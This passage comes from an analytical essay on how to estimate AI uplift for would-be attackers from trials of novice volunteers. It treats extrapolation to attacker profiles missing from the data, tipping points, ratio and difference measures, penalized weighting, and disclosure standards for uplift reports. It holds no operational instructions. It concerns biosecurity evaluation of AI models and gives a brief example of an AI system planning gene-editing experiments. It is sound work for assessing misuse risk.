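| Logistic regression | 8.6 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Multiply the effects | 10 | 4.8 | 42% |
| AI supplies exactly what these attackers lack | 40 | 10.8 | 74% |

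For the last row, suppose the task takes some skill, a lot of persistence and a piece of knowledge that is hard to find online. Attackers with both the skill and the persistence fail mainly because they lack the knowledge. AI provides it, and their success rate rises from 14% to 54%. Volunteers with only one of the two traits get the same knowledge, but most still fail because they lack the other trait. Their measured uplifts stay at 4 and 5 points, so the trial's results do not change.

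The empty cell holds 20% of the attackers in every row, but it accounts for a third of the additive total and about three quarters of the total in the last row.

The first five totals come from models that don't allow for a large gain requiring both traits. Their agreement to within 1.2 points is therefore no evidence against such a gain, though an analyst might mistake it for a sign that the estimate is robust.

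Averaging also hides differences between the models. The cell holds a fifth of the attackers, so a 5-point change in *d* moves the total by only 1 point. The additive and multiplicative totals are close, at 4.2 and 4.8, but the estimated gain for attackers in the cell is 7 points under the additive model and 10 under the multiplicative one.

An estimate for attackers differs from the trial's own result because of reweighting as well as extrapolation. The volunteers' average uplift is 3.0 points. Reweighting them to match the covered attackers raises it to 3.5, and adding the empty cell under the additive model raises it to 4.2. Reweighting alone can have a large effect. In the Ugandan cash-grant experiment that Huang reanalyzes, weighting the participants to match the region's population cut the estimated effect on vocational training from 337 hours to 207, before any adjustment for people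 missing from the experiment. An analyst should report the effects of reweighting and extrapolation separately, since only extrapolation depends on people nobody observed.

### The tipping point

Statisticians use the term "tipping point" for the value of *d* at which a decision would change. If the covered profiles contribute *c*, the uncovered share is *u*, and the decision changes when average uplift reaches *T*, then

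tipping point = (*T* − *c*) / *u*.

If a company would withhold an AI model once average uplift reached 6 points, the tipping point is a *d* of (6 − 2.8)/0.2 = 16 points. None of the five ordinary models predicts a *d* that high, but the scenario with a *d* of 40 far exceeds it.

People who know the work can judge a tipping point more easily if the analyst converts it into success rates. In every covered profile, AI multiplies the success rate by 1.5. If it does the same in the empty cell, a gain of 16 points would require these attackers to succeed 32% of the time without AI, but no covered profile succeeds more than 10% of the time without it. If they succeed 14% of the time without AI, as the additive model predicts, AI would have to slightly more than double their rate, to 30%.

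Huang also suggests judging plausibility by comparing the missing group with groups in the data. The analyst treats each covered profile in turn as missing and checks how far its uplift is from the average of the others. In the invented trial the largest gap is 2.4 points, between people with neither trait, who gain 2, and the other covered attackers, who gain 4.4 on average. At the tipping point, the empty cell would be 12.5 points above the covered average, about five times the largest gap. Everyone in the comparison lacks at least one trait, so it cannot reveal a gain that depends on having both, and the tipping point may be less remote than it looks.

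The tipping point also depends on the attacker model. Suppose a threat assessment gives only the separate totals, 40% of attackers with partial skill and 50% with high persistence. If a share *u* has both traits, the covered profiles contribute 4.2 − 7*u* points, and

average uplift = 4.2 + *u*(*d* − 7).

For the average to reach 6 points, *d* must reach 25 points if 10% of attackers have both traits, but only 11.5 if 40% do. Under the additive model *d* is 7, so the last term disappears and the average is 4.2 points whatever the value of *u*. An analyst who used only that model would wrongly conclude that the share of attackers with both traits doesn't matter.

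Sampling error can matter more than any of this. With 200 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the covered profiles' contribution runs from about −4.5 to 10.1 points. The covered attackers alone could therefore push the average past 6, so a tipping point of 16 would be falsely reassuring. With 20,000 volunteers, the upper end of the interval is about 3.5 points, which would lower the tipping point to about 12. A cautious analyst would report both 12 and 16.

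### Applying the laboratory trial's ratio

Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The uplift this implies depends on how often attackers succeed without AI, which nobody has measured. The table shows the implied uplift for four assumed success rates.

| Assumed success without AI | Uplift at a ratio of 1.42 (points) | Range for ratios of 0.74 to 2.62 (points) |
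|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.2 | −2.6 to 16.2 |
| 30% | 12.6 | −7.8 to 48.6 |
| 40% | 16.8 | −10.4 to an impossible 64.8 |

In the last row, the upper ratio implies that attackers with AI succeed 104.8% of the time. The implied success rate exceeds 100% whenever the assumed rate is above about 38%.

Every row uses the same trial result, but the uplift at 30% is thirty times the uplift at 1%. The credible interval leaves out this variation because it covers only uncertainty about the ratio. Experts can disagree widely about success rates, as superforecasters (8%) and virologists (30%) did about novices. If they gave the same estimates for attackers, the uplift would be 3.4 points by the superforecasters' estimate and 12.6 points by the virologists'.

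At a ratio of 1.42, uplift reaches 6 points if attackers succeed at least 14% of the time without AI. At the upper ratio of 2.62, a rate of 3.7% is enough.

A small group with a high success rate can dominate the total. Suppose 75% of attackers are novices who succeed 5% of the time without AI, and 25% are trained people who succeed 30% of the time. If the ratio is 1.42 for everyone, the average uplift is

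0.75 × 2.1 + 0.25 × 12.6 ≈ 4.7 points.

Two thirds of this average comes from the trained quarter, although the trial included no trained people. The average would fall to 2.3 points if the trained quarter's ratio were 1.1 and rise to 9.1 points if it were 2.

When ratios differ between profiles, the order of the calculation matters. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) derives a formula that multiplies each profile's ratio by that profile's success rate before averaging. With ratios of 1.42 for novices and 1.1 for trained people, this gives the correct 2.3 points. Multiplying the average ratio by the average success rate would give 3.8 points.

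### Ratios, odds ratios and differences

The analyst also has to decide which measure of the effect to extrapolate. Suppose novices complete a typical task 20% of the time without AI and 28.4% of the time with it. AI adds 8.4 percentage points, multiplies the success rate by 1.42 and multiplies the odds of success by about 1.59. The table applies each measure to attackers with other unaided success rates.

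| Attackers' success without AI | Same difference (points) | Same odds ratio (points) | Same ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 6.4 | impossible |

All three measures describe the novices' results equally well, but their estimates differ more the further the attackers' success rate is from the novices'. For attackers who succeed 60% of the time without AI, assuming a constant ratio gives an estimate three times as large as assuming a constant difference.

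In the laboratory trial, the ranking of tasks by uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. Cell culture had the largest difference of the five tasks, with success 13.6 points higher in the AI group, but the ratio was only 1.25 because more than half of the internet group succeeded. On a task that involved measuring a quantity of RNA, success rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, which is a difference of only 3.8 points but the highest ratio of the five, at 1.58. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't establish which task AI helps with most.

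The estimate also depends on which trial the analyst uses. Zhang found an odds ratio of 4.16 on computer-based biology problems (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For attackers who succeed 30% of the time without AI, that implies an uplift of 34 points (23 to 45), compared with 12.6 from the laboratory trial's odds ratio. Both trials recruited novices, so most of this gap probably reflects the different tasks, and an analyst modeling physical work has little reason to use the larger number.

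### Does experience change the effect?

Applying the laboratory ratio to trained attackers assumes that training does not change it. Hong and colleagues tested whether several traits changed AI's effect, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each trait, they compared a statistical model in which AI had the same effect on everyone's odds with one in which the effect varied with the trait. The table shows the factor by which one additional standard deviation of each trait multiplied AI's odds ratio.

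| Trait | Change in AI's odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with language models | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Number of YouTube searches | × 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

None of the tests showed a clear change. Reasoning scores and YouTube use are also poorly suited to this kind of test because AI access could have influenced both. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the study and searched YouTube during it.

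The result for biology experience matters most for trained attackers, but it is very imprecise. Judging by the width of the interval, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if one standard deviation of experience changed AI's odds ratio by a factor of about 2.7 or more. It would probably have missed a smaller change that still mattered.

A larger trial with the same recruitment rules would give a more precise answer, but only about novices. Average experience was 4.4 points out of 30 in the internet group and 5.0 in the AI group, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. For cell culture, the average was about half a point out of 6 and the median was zero. The test for an effect of experience therefore compared people who had never grown cells with people who had hardly ever done so. If AI advice becomes useful only after someone has a few months of practice, a trial like this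 would find no effect of experience, however many novices it enrolled.

An experienced person with a score of about 19 would be three standard deviations above the average. If the trend stayed linear in log odds, AI's odds ratio for that person would be 0.68³, or 0.31, times the average participant's. The ends of the confidence interval give multipliers of 0.04 and 2.5, so AI might be useless or harmful to this person, or might help them far more than it helps a novice.

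Hong and colleagues suggest that people with domain knowledge can make better use of AI, and cite changes in participants' opinions as evidence. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model. These findings suggest that novices got less out of AI than people expected. They are only indirect evidence about experts, who might have been disappointed too.

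The opposing argument is that skilled people need AI less, as Chan and colleagues expect of experts in the relevant field. The trial's estimates offer at most weak support for this. Each additional standard deviation of biology experience was associated with 1.21 times the odds of success in the internet group but only 0.82 times in the AI group, as if AI partly replaced experience, though neither figure differs clearly from 1.

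However, experts do not know everything AI could tell them. Chan and colleagues cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% in their own specialties. They also describe gene-editing experiments that an AI system planned and junior researchers carried out successfully. Junior researchers are closer to the "partial skill" profile than novices are, but the review gives no success rate for similar people working without the system, so the result does not measure uplift.

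The disagreement is about why partially skilled people fail. The value of *d* could be well above 10 points if they mostly lack knowledge that AI can put into words, but below 4 if they mostly lack manual skill, equipment or time. A trial could investigate this by recording why each attempt failed.

### Penalizing extrapolation

The comparisons so far treat each model separately. Arbour and colleagues developed a method that penalizes the negative weights through which a linear model extrapolates. By gradually increasing the penalty, analysts can see how the estimate changes as the model goes from extrapolating freely to not extrapolating at all.

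Let *X*ᵢ be volunteer *i*'s covariates, *w*ᵢ that volunteer's weight, and *x*\* the covariates of the attackers whose outcome the analyst wants to predict. The method chooses the weights that minimize

‖Σ *w*ᵢ*X*ᵢ − *x*\*‖² + *λ* Σ *w*ᵢ² + *γ* Σ |*w*ᵢ| ‖*X*ᵢ‖^*α*,

where the last sum includes only volunteers with negative weights. The first term is the imbalance, or how far the weighted volunteers are from the attackers. The second discourages very large weights, which would make the estimate noisy. The third is the penalty on extrapolation, which is higher for volunteers far from the center of the data. If *γ* is zero, negative weights cost nothing and the result resembles ordinary regression. If *γ* is large enough, no weight is negative.

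Arbour and colleagues recommend choosing *λ* by cross-validation with *γ* at zero, then increasing *γ* in steps until no weights are negative. At each step, the analyst records the estimate, the imbalance and the negative influence (the share of total absolute weight that is negative). They advise against searching for the best *γ*, because the purpose is to see how much the estimate depends on it. An analyst who needs a single number can use the largest *γ* that changes the estimate by less than a limit set in advance.

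The table applies a simplified version to the empty cell of the invented trial. This version omits the *λ* term, makes the weights sum to one and penalizes all negative weight equally.

| *γ* | Weight on people with neither trait | Weight on each group with one trait | Weighted share with each trait (target 100%) | Negative influence | *d* (points) | Average uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
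| 0 | −1 | 1 | 100% | 33% | 7 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 5.75 | 3.95 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 4.5 | 3.7 |

With no penalty, the method reproduces the additive model. As the penalty rises, *d* falls from 7 to 4.5 points, the average for people with one trait, but the weighted volunteers also resemble the attackers less. When *d* reaches 4.5, half of the weight is on people with partial skill and half on people with high persistence, although every attacker in the cell has both traits. Changing the penalty trades one kind of error for another, so neither end of the range is the safe choice.

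### The opioid trial

Arbour and colleagues tried the method on START, a trial that randomly assigned 1,271 people with opioid addiction to methadone or buprenorphine. They wanted to know how the choice of drug affected relapse within 24 weeks among Hispanic women who had used amphetamines and benzodiazepines. Earlier work had found too few such women in the trial. They took the target group's characteristics from records of admissions to publicly funded treatment programs between 2015 and 2017.

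With almost no penalty, the estimates matched those of linear regression and suggested that methadone led to fewer relapses than buprenorphine. As the penalty increased, the estimated effect moved toward zero, and at smaller values of *λ* it sometimes changed sign. Negative influence fell while the imbalance grew, as in the invented trial.

The change of sign shows that the apparent benefit for this group depended heavily on extrapolation. It does not show that methadone is worse for these women, because at high penalties the weighted participants no longer resemble them closely and the estimate increasingly describes other people. Arbour and colleagues recommend caution about any estimate for this group and say that a credible answer requires more representative trial data.

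The method works less well as a safety check for uplift estimates, because it can make an estimate look stable when it is not. If all three covered profiles had gained 4 points, *d* would be 4 at every value of *γ*, even if attackers with both traits really gained 40. Changing the penalty shows how much a linear prediction depends on negative weights, but it cannot detect an interaction that appears only in the empty cell.

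The analyst also has to apply the method to the missing profile separately, as Arbour and colleagues did for the women in the opioid trial. When the additive model's estimate is averaged over all the invented attackers, no weight is negative, so the penalty has no effect and the estimate stays at 4.2 points however high *γ* is.

### What an uplift report should disclose

Readers need four items to judge how much of an uplift estimate comes from extrapolation. The table gives them for the invented trial.

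| Item | Entry for the invented trial |
|---|---|
| Uncovered share | 20% of modeled attackers, all with partial skill and high persistence |
| Contribution to the total | 1.4 of 4.2 points under the additive model |
| Results under several model forms | 3.6 to 4.8 points under five ordinary models; 10.8 if AI supplies exactly what these attackers lack |
| Tipping point | Average uplift reaches 6 points if the uncovered attackers gain 16 |

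The attacker model is nearly always uncertain, so the uncovered share should usually be reported with a range. The table should include the scenario with a *d* of 40 even if nobody considers it likely, because readers who see only the five ordinary models will underestimate how far the total could move.

If the analyst carries over a ratio, the report should also give the assumed success rate without AI, its source, and the uplift at a few other rates. "AI raises success by 42%" could mean an uplift of less than half a percentage point or more than 12 points, depending on the success rate without AI.

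Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. This is especially useful when some profiles have no volunteers, because a reader can replace the analyst's value for one profile without redoing the rest. For example, a reader who thinks that persistent, partially skilled attackers gain 12 points can add 20% of 12 to the 2.8 points from the other profiles to get an average of 5.2.

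The company should choose the threshold for the tipping point before it sees the trial's results. Otherwise it could pick a threshold just high enough for its model to pass.
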